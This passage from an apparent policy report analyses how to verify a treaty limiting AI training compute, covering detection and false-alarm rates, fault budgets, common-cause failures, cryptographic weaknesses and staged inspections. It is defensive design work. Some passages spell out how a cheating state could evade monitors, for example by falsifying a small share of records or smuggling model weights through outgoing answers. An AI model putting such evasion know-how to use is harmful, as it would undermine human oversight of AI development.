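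These cases can't show how often fear of exposure prevents cheating, because a state that decides not to cheat leaves no incident to study. But they show that the risk of exposure alone may not stop a state that values the forbidden capability highly or expects a weak response. The covert-adversary assumption is reasonable for a state that wants the agreement to survive, since exposure would free its rival to resume training, but poor for a state that is ready to leave as soon as its secret model is finished.

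### Combining the layers

If three layers detect a violation with probabilities p1, p2 and p3, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3)

Three layers that each detect 80 per cent of violations would together detect 99.2 per cent if the layers are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes failure in the others no more likely. If they share a weakness, the combined figure could be as low as 80 per cent.

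False alarms add up in the same way. If each of the three layers has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and any one of them can raise the alarm, the combined rate is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14 per cent. The parties could reduce this rate by requiring alarms from two or all three layers. The table assumes independent layers, and the last column assumes monthly checks at 100 honest sites.

| Layers that must agree | Detection if each layer catches 80% | Detection if each layer catches 50% | False alarms per check | False alarms in total |
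|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 88% | 14% | 171 a year |
| Any two | 90% | 50% | 0.7% | 9 a year |
| All three | 51% | 13% | 0.01% | One every 7 years |

Requiring all three layers to detect a violation before raising an alarm would make the regime less likely to catch it than any single layer. Requiring two works only when at least two layers can detect the violation. If the Prover hid 10,000 chips in an undeclared building, the taps and meters at its declared sites would register nothing unusual, and only a satellite image would provide evidence of the violation.

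It is better to let any one layer start a confidential re-test, and to require further evidence before accusing anyone. Suppose the re-test confirms 99 per cent of real violations and repeats only 5 per cent of the false alarms. The process would then detect 98 per cent of violations, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent, the same rate as when two layers must agree. This depends on the re-test not repeating the first test's mistake, and on the Prover having kept the records.

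### What an alarm proves

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a system could detect every violation by declaring one every time (O'Neill, 1991, *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*). Yet in the 1970s, US intelligence agencies used a scale that rated verification as "high confidence" if it would detect at least 90 per cent of violations, and the scale did not include a false-alarm rate.

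The strength of an alarm also depends on how likely a violation seemed beforehand. If v is that earlier probability, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a violation once the alarm has sounded:

(p × v) ÷ (p × v + α × (1 − v))

Suppose an old system detects 80 per cent of violations, with 5 per cent false alarms, and the Verifier thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the Prover is cheating. An alarm raises that to 80 per cent. A new system detects 95 per cent of violations, with 4 per cent false alarms. The Prover knows this and is much less likely to cheat, so the Verifier's estimate before any alarm falls to 2 per cent. An alarm from the new system raises it to only 33 per cent.

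The better system has produced more ambiguous evidence, as O'Neill's title suggests, but it is still better because there are fewer violations and fewer false alarms. Officials who expect improved technology to end all doubt will be disappointed and may wrongly blame the equipment.

Whether to accuse depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Under a simplified version of O'Neill's rule, if a false accusation would do three times as much harm as ignoring a real violation, the Verifier should accuse only when the probability of a violation is above 75 per cent. One alarm from the new system leaves the probability well below that. A second alarm from an independent layer with the same error rates would raise it to 92 per cent. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

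### Allowing for honest faults

If the auditing environment hashes a stored record and the result doesn't match the hash from the tap, the Prover may have altered the record, or one bit may have flipped in storage. The mismatch doesn't show which happened, because changing even one bit gives a completely different hash.

A second copy of every record would resolve many of these cases. If the second copy matches the hash, the first was damaged and the Prover has shown that it kept the original. The parties also need to agree on how many unexplained mismatches to allow, and they could base that limit on trials in which nobody is cheating.

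Suppose the Verifier checks 10,000 records a month and trials have shown that about one in 5,000 fails for innocent reasons. An honest site would average two failures a month. If six or more failures triggered an investigation, an honest site would be investigated in about 2 per cent of months. A Prover that falsified 0.1 per cent of its records would average 12 failures and be investigated in 98 per cent of months. If it falsified only 0.02 per cent, it would average four failures and avoid investigation in nearly four months out of five.

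That may be acceptable for a limit on computation. If the falsified records concealed 0.02 per cent of the site's work, the hidden total would be about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, well below even a limit of 10^24. The same budget is far too high to prevent theft. If 0.02 per cent of the site's answers carried as much hidden data as possible, a thief could extract a 200-gigabyte model in about 27 days. The parties should set a much lower budget for outgoing traffic than for records of internal work.

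### From a mismatch to a finding

The investigation procedure that Cankaya leaves to the negotiators should require more disclosure at each step. For a mismatch that exceeds the fault budget, it could look like this:

| Deadline | Action | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The Prover preserves all copies and fault logs, and pauses the affected pod | Nothing yet, but the evidence is safe |
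| Day 1 | The auditing environment tests the backup and repeats the job on different machines | A match points to a storage or hardware fault |
| Day 3 | The Verifier samples more records from the same pod, week and software version | No further mismatches suggest an isolated fault |
| Day 5 | The Prover gives the auditing environment repair records, software history and neighbouring traffic | An explanation counts if it reproduces the mismatch |
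| Day 7 | Inspectors examine the pod's tap, cables, meter and chips | Tampering, or a defect that the earlier tests missed |
| Day 10 | The joint technical body issues its finding | Fault, violation or unexplained |

The third step resembles the follow-up sampling that the IAEA plans after finding a defective item. The sampling rule gives the number of further checks needed. If a tenth of the pod's records were false, 29 more checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding another false one.

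The fifth step is similar to the IAEA's special inspections, which can go beyond the places and information that routine inspections cover. The agency must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. This causes a delay that an AI treaty should rule out in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest that a regime could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself and presume that the refusing party has something to hide. The same should apply to a missed deadline.

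Pausing the pod removes the Prover's incentive to stall. A pod of 400 chips is 0.4 per cent of the example site, so an honest Prover would lose about 0.01 per cent of its yearly capacity over ten idle days. The treaty should limit how many pods the Verifier can pause at once. Otherwise the Verifier could use minor faults to slow its rival down. If mismatches appear in many pods at the same time, inspectors should set out on the first day.

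### When the answer comes too late

Avenhaus also models inspections in which the violator's gain grows with every day it escapes detection, but the penalty is fixed. If the penalty exceeds what the violator could gain in a year, one thorough annual inspection is enough, and extra visits only add false alarms. Otherwise the inspector has to visit more often. A training run makes the problem harder because much of the gain comes at the end, when the model is ready to use.

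The relevant delay is the time until the next sample plus the time needed to investigate. The table shows how much forbidden work the Prover could finish before the ten-day procedure ends, assuming the first sample catches the violation and the chips keep running.

| Sampling | Longest delay | Work by 10,000 chips | Work by all 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 40 days | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
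| Weekly | 17 days | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Daily | 11 days | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

With monthly sampling, the whole site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP before the technical body reached its finding, whereas with weekly sampling the run would be little more than half done by then. Weekly sampling need not take more work, because the Verifier can divide the 29 monthly checks into about seven a week. If 10,000 chips were diverted, the first week's checks would have a 52 per cent chance of exposing the violation, and the chance after four weeks would still be about 95 per cent.

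No version of this procedure is fast enough for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which the whole site could reach in hours. The Verifier would learn of the violation only after the model existed, and the Prover could have copied the model by then. With a limit this low, the regime has to prevent the run physically, for example by restricting the links between chips, or rely on the threat of punishment.

Stored records make that threat more credible. Cankaya notes that the Verifier can re-examine old evidence with newer software, so a cheater also has to evade tests developed later. The parties should therefore keep the records for years after a run, even if the first audit found nothing wrong.

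## Testing whether the layers can fail together

Three layers that each catch 90 per cent of violations would together miss only one in 1,000 if they failed independently. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that a single cause, such as a stolen signing key, disables all three. The share of violations they miss becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051

Together, the existing layers would miss about one in 20 violations. Adding a fourth layer that depends on the same key would barely change that rate, whereas an equally accurate layer that doesn't use the key would cut it to about one in 200. A new layer's independence from the existing ones can therefore matter more than its accuracy, which is why nuclear inspectors want dual systems without a common failure mode.

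### The beta-factor model

Engineers who design safety systems for reactors and chemical plants have the same problem. Their most common tool is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that it splits each component's failures into two groups. A share β has a cause that disables every component at once, and the rest are independent. If each of n layers misses a share m of violations, the share that all of them miss is roughly:

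β × m + ((1 − β) × m)^n

The table applies this to three layers that each miss 10 per cent.

| β | Violations that all three layers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 10% |

β is a share of each layer's failures, not a share of all violations. A β of 5 per cent is therefore much milder than the 5 per cent chance in the opening example, which corresponds to a β of about 34 per cent.

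Engineers often estimate β with a checklist. The checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives values from 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and from 0.5 to 5 per cent for the electronics that process their readings. An older checklist gives values from 0.1 to 30 per cent and puts more weight on operating procedures than on physical separation. Rausand and Lundteigen note that critics find the IEC scores somewhat arbitrary.

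These values also describe accidental failures. A Prover would look for a shared weakness and cheat only when it could exploit one, so β could be much higher in AI verification, where nobody has measured it.

Rausand and Lundteigen divide the cause of a shared failure into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to that fault, such as the same software, staff or location. If a flaw in a hashing program corrupts both the tap records and the meter records, the flaw is the root cause and the use of one program for both is the coupling factor. The parties can list what their layers have in common even though they cannot foresee every flaw.

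### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The obvious way to avoid shared mistakes is to have separate teams build each layer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written separately also fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide whether to launch a missile, based on 241 yes-or-no conditions. The students tested their own work, and each program then had to pass 200 more tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on one million inputs chosen to resemble real use.

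Six programs never failed, and the average program failed 700 times in a million tests. If the failures had been independent, a majority vote of three programs would have failed only about 1.5 times in a million (3 × 0.0007²). Three-program votes actually failed 40 times in a million on average. Voting therefore made failures about 17 times rarer, when independence would have made them more than 400 times rarer. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

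Distance and experience did not prevent shared failures. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. One participant had more than ten years of professional experience, yet the failures in that participant's program were correlated with those in the program of a student who had none. The underlying mistakes often looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, so a reviewer searching for identical errors would have missed them.

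Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students objected that the programming had been too casual, the 200 tests too few and the task too small. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the 200 tests only confirmed that the programs were good enough to study. They add that UCLA's own experiment never tested for independence. Its 64-page specification also fixed much of the design, so the programmers had less room to differ.

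Their best evidence is a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part. It used methods close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. But the effect was much smaller than in the original experiment. According to the rounded figures in the reply, votes among three programs failed about twice as often as independence would predict, compared with 27 times in the original.

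These were all small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the task they studied. The experiments therefore don't provide a value of β for an AI treaty, but they show that using separate teams is not enough to justify multiplying the layers' miss rates.

### Hard cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separate teams might fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. If θ is the share of programmers whose programs would fail on a given input, the chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is:

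average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers never communicate.

The same reasoning applies to verification layers. Suppose a Prover could disguise a secret run in ten ways, and each layer misses 10 per cent of violations on average.

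| How hard the disguises are | One layer misses | Three layers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer misses all ten kinds 10% of the time | 10% | 0.1% |
| Each layer misses nine kinds 1% of the time and one kind 91% of the time | 10% | 7.5% |

Both averages assume that the Prover picks a disguise at random. A Prover that knew which disguise was hardest to detect would always use it, and all three layers would miss 75 per cent of its violations. Adding a layer that is mediocre overall but good at detecting that disguise would help more than adding another with an excellent average.

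Majority voting can even raise the error rate on hard inputs. If 60 per cent of programmers would get an input wrong, a vote among three programs gives the wrong answer 65 per cent of the time. The auditing environment in Cankaya's design avoids this by releasing a verdict only if all its systems agree.

The parties can look for shared failures by staging violations and recording which layers catch each one. If at least one layer catches every one of 59 staged violations, the Verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the layers together miss less than 5 per cent of violations of that kind. Confirming a miss rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 staged violations, all of them caught. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* reaches a similar conclusion about software that people's lives depend on, where the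 required failure rates are so low that no experiment could establish that separately written versions fail independently.

The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. They suggest that testers may overlook the same cases as programmers. Each side should therefore let the other side's experts design some of the staged violations.

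### An audit of shared causes

The parties can also search the design itself. The table lists eight things that a layered AI regime is likely to share.

| Shared cause | What could fail together | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Attestation, taps and auditing computers, if one factory made all their chips | Each side makes the chips it relies on |
| Signing key | Every tap, meter and guarantee processor that accepts firmware signed with the key | Different keys for different kinds of device, with several signers for each |
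| Random-number source | Signatures, random sampling and memory challenges | Both sides contribute numbers, and the devices combine them |
| Clock | Location timing and the matching of traffic to power readings | Each side keeps its own clock and compares it with the other's |
| Chip register | Compute accounting, random chip checks and the lookup of chips' keys | Searches that don't start from the register, and a second count from factory records |
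| Guards and inspectors | Seals, cameras, taps, meters and cable checks | Mixed teams whose members watch each other |
| Analysis software | Every layer whose data it processes | Separately written programs, tested on the same staged violations |
| One AI model as inspector | Review of traffic, power readings and camera footage | Models from different developers, fixed tests and human spot checks |

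A faulty random-number generator built into every tap could expose all their secret keys, even if each tap had a different one. Many devices sign with ECDSA, a signature method that needs a fresh secret number for each signature. If a device uses the same number twice, anyone who has both signatures can calculate its secret key.

Using one AI model for several inspections creates a similar danger. Baker and colleagues see some advantages in AI auditors, which can design new tests as they go and have their memories wiped of confidential information afterwards. But if the same model read both the traffic records and the power data, a Prover would need to find only one way to mislead it. Models from different developers may still find the same cases hard, as the students did, so the staged violations should be used to measure how often the models miss the same ones.

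For each row, the parties should ask which layers would still work. If the register omitted 5,000 chips at the example site, compute accounting and random checks would both miss them. But the power meter doesn't rely on the register, and it would read up to 105 MW at a site that should draw no more than 100 MW.

Corrupt inspectors would be much more dangerous. They could ignore an untapped fibre, a cable that bypasses the meter and a camera pointing the wrong way, all on one visit. Cankaya treats physical security as a prerequisite for the whole system and suggests choosing guards and inspectors from diverse backgrounds. The United States and China should each have at least one person present whenever anyone opens a monitoring device.

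Failures that the Verifier would not notice deserve the most attention. A power cut might stop every tap at a site, but the Verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped arriving. Cankaya points out that a cheating Prover has to stop the monitors from producing true records and also make them produce plausible false ones. The parties should therefore rank shared causes of failure first by whether they would let someone forge evidence, then by how many devices they could shut down.

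### Are the six layers independent?

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent". This is more convincing across the groups of chips, outside devices and people than within each group. A flaw in Nvidia's firmware, for example, has no effect on a power meter or a whistleblower.

The network-tap and sensor layers rely on the same kind of trusted computers, and they also overlap in how they find hidden chips. One tracks chips from the factory. The other relies on locked servers that refuse forbidden work, but someone still has to make sure that all the servers, including old ones, have the locks. Baker and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with locks built into the chips, which offer only partial redundancy because the Verifier first has to find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters.

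The three layers that rely on people share an even clearer weakness, because a state could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence at once by using a small group of loyal, closely watched staff. Automation would weaken all three further. The intelligence layer would retain some value, because agencies can also intercept communications or break into computers.

Six independent layers that each catch half of all violations would together miss 1.6 per cent. If each of the three groups worked like a single layer, the six together would miss 12.5 per cent. The real miss rate probably lies between these figures, and a regime should not claim the lower one until tests support it.

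The layers can also strengthen each other. A state that tampers with chips needs people to do the work, and any of them might reveal it. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that many people would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several approvals. Dorschel and colleagues, however, think that one person with access to the design files could insert a backdoor. This protection therefore depends on how well the factory enforces its approval rules, and joint inspectors should check that enforcement.

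### Cryptography as a shared cause in 2026

Almost every electronic layer uses signatures and hashes, so a flaw in one algorithm could undermine attestation, firmware updates and traffic records at the same time. Several events in 2026 made this risk more immediate.

The first concerned HAWK, a signature method that was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. In July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no devices needed replacing.

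On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main new standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures. One paper describes how a quantum computer could attack these standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep to their existing schedules for adopting the standards, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

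Two days later, US agencies issued a different warning. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that several AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's papers, but would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Experts interviewed for one article saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly to new algorithms (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

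The secrecy is itself a problem for a treaty. The NCSC learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. If the discovery affected the signatures on chip reports, the United States might know how to forge them while China still trusted them. The parties should agree to tell each other about any flaw in an algorithm that the regime uses, but neither can verify that the other does. Each side therefore needs some evidence that doesn't depend on cryptography.

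### Which algorithms the regime depends on

| Algorithm | Use in verification | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA signatures | Attestation reports from Nvidia, Intel and AMD chips | No published break, but officials have not named the affected algorithms |
| RSA signatures | Many firmware files and certificates | The same; the US National Security Agency (NSA) suggests 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap |
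| SHA-2 hashes | Commitments, firmware measurements and public logs | No published break, with the same uncertainty |
| ML-DSA signatures | Likely replacement for ECDSA and RSA | A theoretical quantum attack; the standard is unchanged |
| HAWK signatures | None | Withdrawn |

A large quantum computer would break ECDSA and RSA signatures but only weaken SHA-2 hashes, so signatures are the more urgent problem for future reports. Old reports are safer because the Verifier already has copies that a forger cannot change.

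Commitments must stay secure for longer, because the Verifier may not open them for years. If someone found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-2 hash, the Prover could prepare an innocent record and a guilty one, send their shared hash, and later reveal only the innocent record. To prevent this, each device could send a second hash from an unrelated method, such as SHA-3. The Prover would then need two files that match under both methods.

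The Prover can compute new hashes of old records while the old hashes are still secure, and the auditing environment can check a sample. The example site could produce up to 1,260 petabytes of records a year. A thousand processor cores, each hashing one gigabyte per second, would process that in about 15 days. The Verifier must receive the new hashes before an attack on the old ones becomes practical, because hashes received later would not prove what the Prover originally recorded.

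Encrypted data needs even earlier protection. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA warns adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications to read later. A rival could do the same with encrypted model weights on their way to a shared auditing environment. This is a good reason to prefer Cankaya's plan, which keeps confidential data inside the site.

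### Changing the algorithms in deployed chips

A software update could let an H100 sign its reports with ML-DSA, but it would not change older parts of the chip, including the identity key burned into its fuses, which certifies the key that signs the reports. Anyone able to forge the identity key's signature could certify a false ML-DSA key. Inspectors could avoid this problem by visiting each chip while they still trust its old signature, having it create a new key, and entering that key in the register themselves.

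The second is the start-up code in read-only memory, which no update can change. If an attacker could forge the signatures this code accepts, the chip would start with malicious firmware, which could misuse the new key. The owner would have to replace the chip, or the Verifier would have to stop relying on its reports. Replacing every chip at the example site would cost $3 billion, at $30,000 per chip.

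Redundancy may not help if every copy has the same weakness. One design that Ansari reviews would build 10,000 small security blocks into each chip, each with its own circuit for checking ECDSA signatures on licences. The blocks would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's area, and an attacker who tampered with a few would still have to get past the others. But a forged licence that passed one block's check could pass all 10,000. The public keys are also part of the chip's permanent layout, so no update could replace them.

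Outside devices are much easier to change. Replacing the taps on the example site's 250 pods would take days or weeks and would leave the AI chips unchanged. Taps with fixed circuits should include two unrelated hash methods from the start, because nobody can add a second one later. Devices that accept updates should require two unrelated signatures on new firmware, such as ML-DSA and a signature built only from hashes. The hash-based signature should not use the same hash method as the commitments, or one flaw could undermine both.

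The US government's schedule shows how long such changes take. An executive order from June 2026 requires agencies to use quantum-resistant signatures on their most important systems by 2031 and to complete the whole transition by 2035. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to swap algorithms as the real measure of readiness. In a treaty device, both sides would have to approve each swap, and rollback protection would have to cover the algorithm as well as the firmware version.

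The parties should also rehearse a sudden failure. For one week, they could treat every ECDSA signature at a site as worthless and see what they could still verify. Inspectors could count chips, examine mechanical seals, trace cables and read the power meters in person. If those checks could not rule out a forbidden run, the parties would need, in a real failure, to limit the links between chips or switch some chips off until replacement signatures were ready.

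## Introducing the layers in stages

Inspectors could start counting chips within months, but chips that enforce a treaty's limits are years away. Governments can wait until every layer is ready, or they can start with the checks that exist and add the others later, as they mostly did in arms control.

### How arms control became more intrusive

SALT I, the missile agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, relied on satellites for verification. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them, and neither had to admit inspectors. Satellites were enough because the agreement limited missile silos and submarines, which are easy to photograph from orbit.

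The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles, many of them carried on trucks, and satellites could not confirm that none were left. The two sides therefore let inspectors into their bases and factories. START I, signed in 1991, also limited warheads. One missile can carry several warheads, so inspectors gained the right to pick a missile and check how many it carried.

Inspectors gained more access as the treaties limited things that were harder to see. An AI agreement would follow the same pattern. Satellites could help verify a ban on new giant data centres, but verifying a limit on training requires evidence from inside the data centre.

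New technology also made some treaties possible. Harack and colleagues note that better ways of verifying missiles widened the political options before the INF Treaty. The superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it until 1990, largely because of doubts about measuring the explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side took instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. Amodo cites this experiment as an inspiration for AI verification.

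*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes from this history that researchers should develop affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing secrets, and that governments should build a verification system early, even if it is incomplete. The early system would establish the legal powers and precedents, so states could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

### Four stages

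The lead times in the table combine published estimates with the example site's figures. The tests in the last column are suggestions.

| Stage | Rules it can verify | Lead time | Access it costs | Test before relying on the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declarations and intelligence | Limits on the number of very large sites | Weeks to months | A list of sites and chips | Declarations agree with sales records and satellite images |
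| 2. Chip counts and resident inspectors | Limits on the number and movement of chips; with slow links between groups, a limit of 10^26 FLOP | Months | Foreign inspectors in the building, but no access to code | Two full counts agree, and inspectors find dummies planted as a test |
| 3. Retrofitted taps and meters | Approved models only; no training; declared runs below 10^26 FLOP | Months for a demonstration, years for a treaty | Foreign devices on the wires and an auditing environment that reads secrets | The monitors catch staged violations and survive attacks by outside experts |
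| 4. Chips with built-in features | Lower limits, such as 10^24 FLOP, including at small sites | About 5½ to 8 years | Joint supervision of design and manufacture | Experts from each side fail to break finished chips |

The first stage cannot verify a limit on training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace external verification, and satellites reveal little about what a known site is computing. But the first stage can show that a state has more large data centres than it admits, and inspectors can use the results to decide where to go next.

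If reading the labels on a server took two minutes, ten inspectors could complete the second stage's physical count of all 12,500 servers at the example site in just over five working days, although they would need longer to confirm that the machines were real. The count would verify a cap on chips, but 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for 12 runs of 10^26. A count alone could rule out even one such run within a year only if the site had fewer than 8,000 chips.

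Scher and Thiergart would close much of this gap with slow links between groups of chips, which they think would require only minor changes to existing technology. Harack and colleagues say rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today. Scher co-wrote both reports, and they differ mainly because Scher and Thiergart assume committed governments, while Harack and colleagues assume secret military and intelligence work. A government planning the second stage should therefore start with commercial sites and not count on the same access to military ones.

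### How long taps and new chips will take

Estimates for the third stage range from months to years. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their boundary device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Harack and colleagues estimate a few years of serious effort, and Scher and Thiergart find that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research first.

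The shorter estimates are for a demonstration, which has to work only once, in front of people who want it to succeed. The longer ones are for a treaty device that both governments have to approve and that has to work at every site for years while a state tries to defeat it. A government should plan around the longer estimates and use cheap demonstrations to find out early whether those estimates are realistic.

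The third stage also increases access the most, because machines that the Verifier controls would read model weights and customer data. In return, the parties could adopt more precise rules. Cankaya says the tap-based system could distinguish training from answering users and confirm that a site runs only approved models. A Prover that wanted to keep foreign machines out could stay in the second stage and accept slow links for longer.

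Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of them to be in use. If work began in December 2026, the fourth stage would begin between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the parties first waited three years to see how the taps performed, it would begin between 2035 and 2037. Even an immediate start might be too late, because the advantage of having only a few advanced chipmakers may fade by about 2032.

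Work on the fourth stage therefore has to begin during the first stage, even though the Verifier would rely on it last. Chinese chipmakers would also have to take part, because a feature that only Nvidia installed would cover a shrinking share of China's chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 while it tried to build up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

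The retrofitted version of FlexHEG could fill part of the gap. Engineers might finish testing it well before new chips are ready, though manufacturing and installing it would take longer.

### Rough checks now or better ones later

The main argument for starting with rough checks is that they can begin sooner. If two states waited two years for better devices, the example site alone could finish 25 runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. A chip count and slow links would not catch every evasion, but they would force a cheater to use hidden chips or train much less efficiently.

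Early inspections would also supply information that the later layers need. The Verifier cannot set a sensible fault budget without knowing how often honest equipment fails, and a power monitor needs readings from ordinary work. Early inspections would also let inspectors and site staff handle a few false alarms together before the stakes rise.

Politicians may mistake a lack of alarms for proof of compliance. Suppose the Verifier thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the Prover is cheating, and the first stage would reveal only one violation in ten. A year without an alarm should lower that estimate to 18 per cent. If the monitors would reveal eight violations in ten, the same year without an alarm would lower it to 5 per cent. Each stage should therefore come with a published list of violations it would probably miss.

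A slow start also gives a cheater time to hide evidence. The example site could finish four runs of 10^26 FLOP during the 120 days that the draft treaty allows for registering chips, and the Prover could move chips or delete records before the first inspector arrived. A partial remedy is to require declarations that describe a date before signing. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides exchanged missile data that described their forces on 1 November 1987, five weeks before they signed.

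An AI agreement could likewise require declarations as of a date before the negotiations became public. On the day they signed, the parties could exchange hashes of their chip registers, existing models, training logs and power records. A Prover could still commit to false records, but it would have to invent them all at once and keep them consistent with whatever inspectors found later.

A temporary stage may also become permanent. The IAEA spent about two decades checking mainly declared nuclear material before the discoveries in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol. A Prover that benefits from weak checks could keep an AI regime in its second stage by disputing the results of every tap trial.

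Deadlines would help only if missing one led to a penalty. The treaty could bar a site from adding chips until its taps had passed their tests, and require it to switch off another tenth of its chips for every three months of delay. An independent technical panel would have to decide who had caused the delay, because otherwise the Verifier could stall the tests to shut down its rival's chips.

With these safeguards, starting early is the better choice. Its main risks come from overstating what the early checks can show, and the parties can avoid that. If they wait, nobody can later monitor the runs that finish in the meantime.

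### Switching chips off

If the monitoring isn't good enough to verify the agreed limit, the parties can turn off some of the chips. It is much easier to verify that a chip is off than that it is doing permitted work. The power drawn by 1,000 hidden chips is easy to overlook at a busy site, but it would be obvious at a site where every rack should be off.

Ansari describes a more automatic version, the "Global Compute Pause Button" proposed by Ramiah and colleagues. It would combine a chip registry, licences that work offline, and tamper-proof limits that stop the chips after a set number of FLOP. Those limits belong to the fourth stage, so for now a pause would depend on inspectors, seals and meters.

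If the example site cost $5 billion and its equipment lasted five years, each day of a pause would waste about $2.7 million, not counting lost customers. A pause would also make any hidden chips more valuable, because their owner could keep training models while all declared competitors had stopped. A long pause therefore needs a better search for hidden sites than a short one does.

The parties could make the pause less disruptive by stopping only the chips they can't yet monitor. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, isolated groups of 128 chips could continue to answer users, while large clusters stayed off until their taps were ready. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, most of the site might have to stop, because a single group of 128 chips could finish a forbidden run. The treaty should state in advance which test results would allow the chips to restart, since a party with fewer chips might want the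 pause to continue indefinitely.

### The first pilots

Two projects are testing parts of the third stage. In its pilot on a rack of H200s, Amodo uses DiFR to check the answers that the network taps record. The company expects verification to improve step by step, checking claims more precisely and resisting attack better. It wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. Its examples include the claim that a cluster only answers users, and the claim that it runs a particular model that has passed safety tests.

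Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a different kind of trial. Each round starts with a claim, such as that a cluster did no training during a given period. Lucid installs monitors to check the claim, and an independent team then tries to defeat them. The first version uses two servers with eight H100s each and tests three claims, one of them about where the computing takes place.

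Amodo's account of both projects, written after the July 2026 appeal by AI workers, reports no results from either. Lucid's agreement to publish failures will make any results more useful, but 16 chips are too few to show how monitors would perform on a large training cluster. The draft treaty wouldn't require a state to register a cluster of only 16 chips.

Lucid also offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. According to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, researchers can test power, network and physical checks there, but the company does not guarantee that any AI chips will be available.

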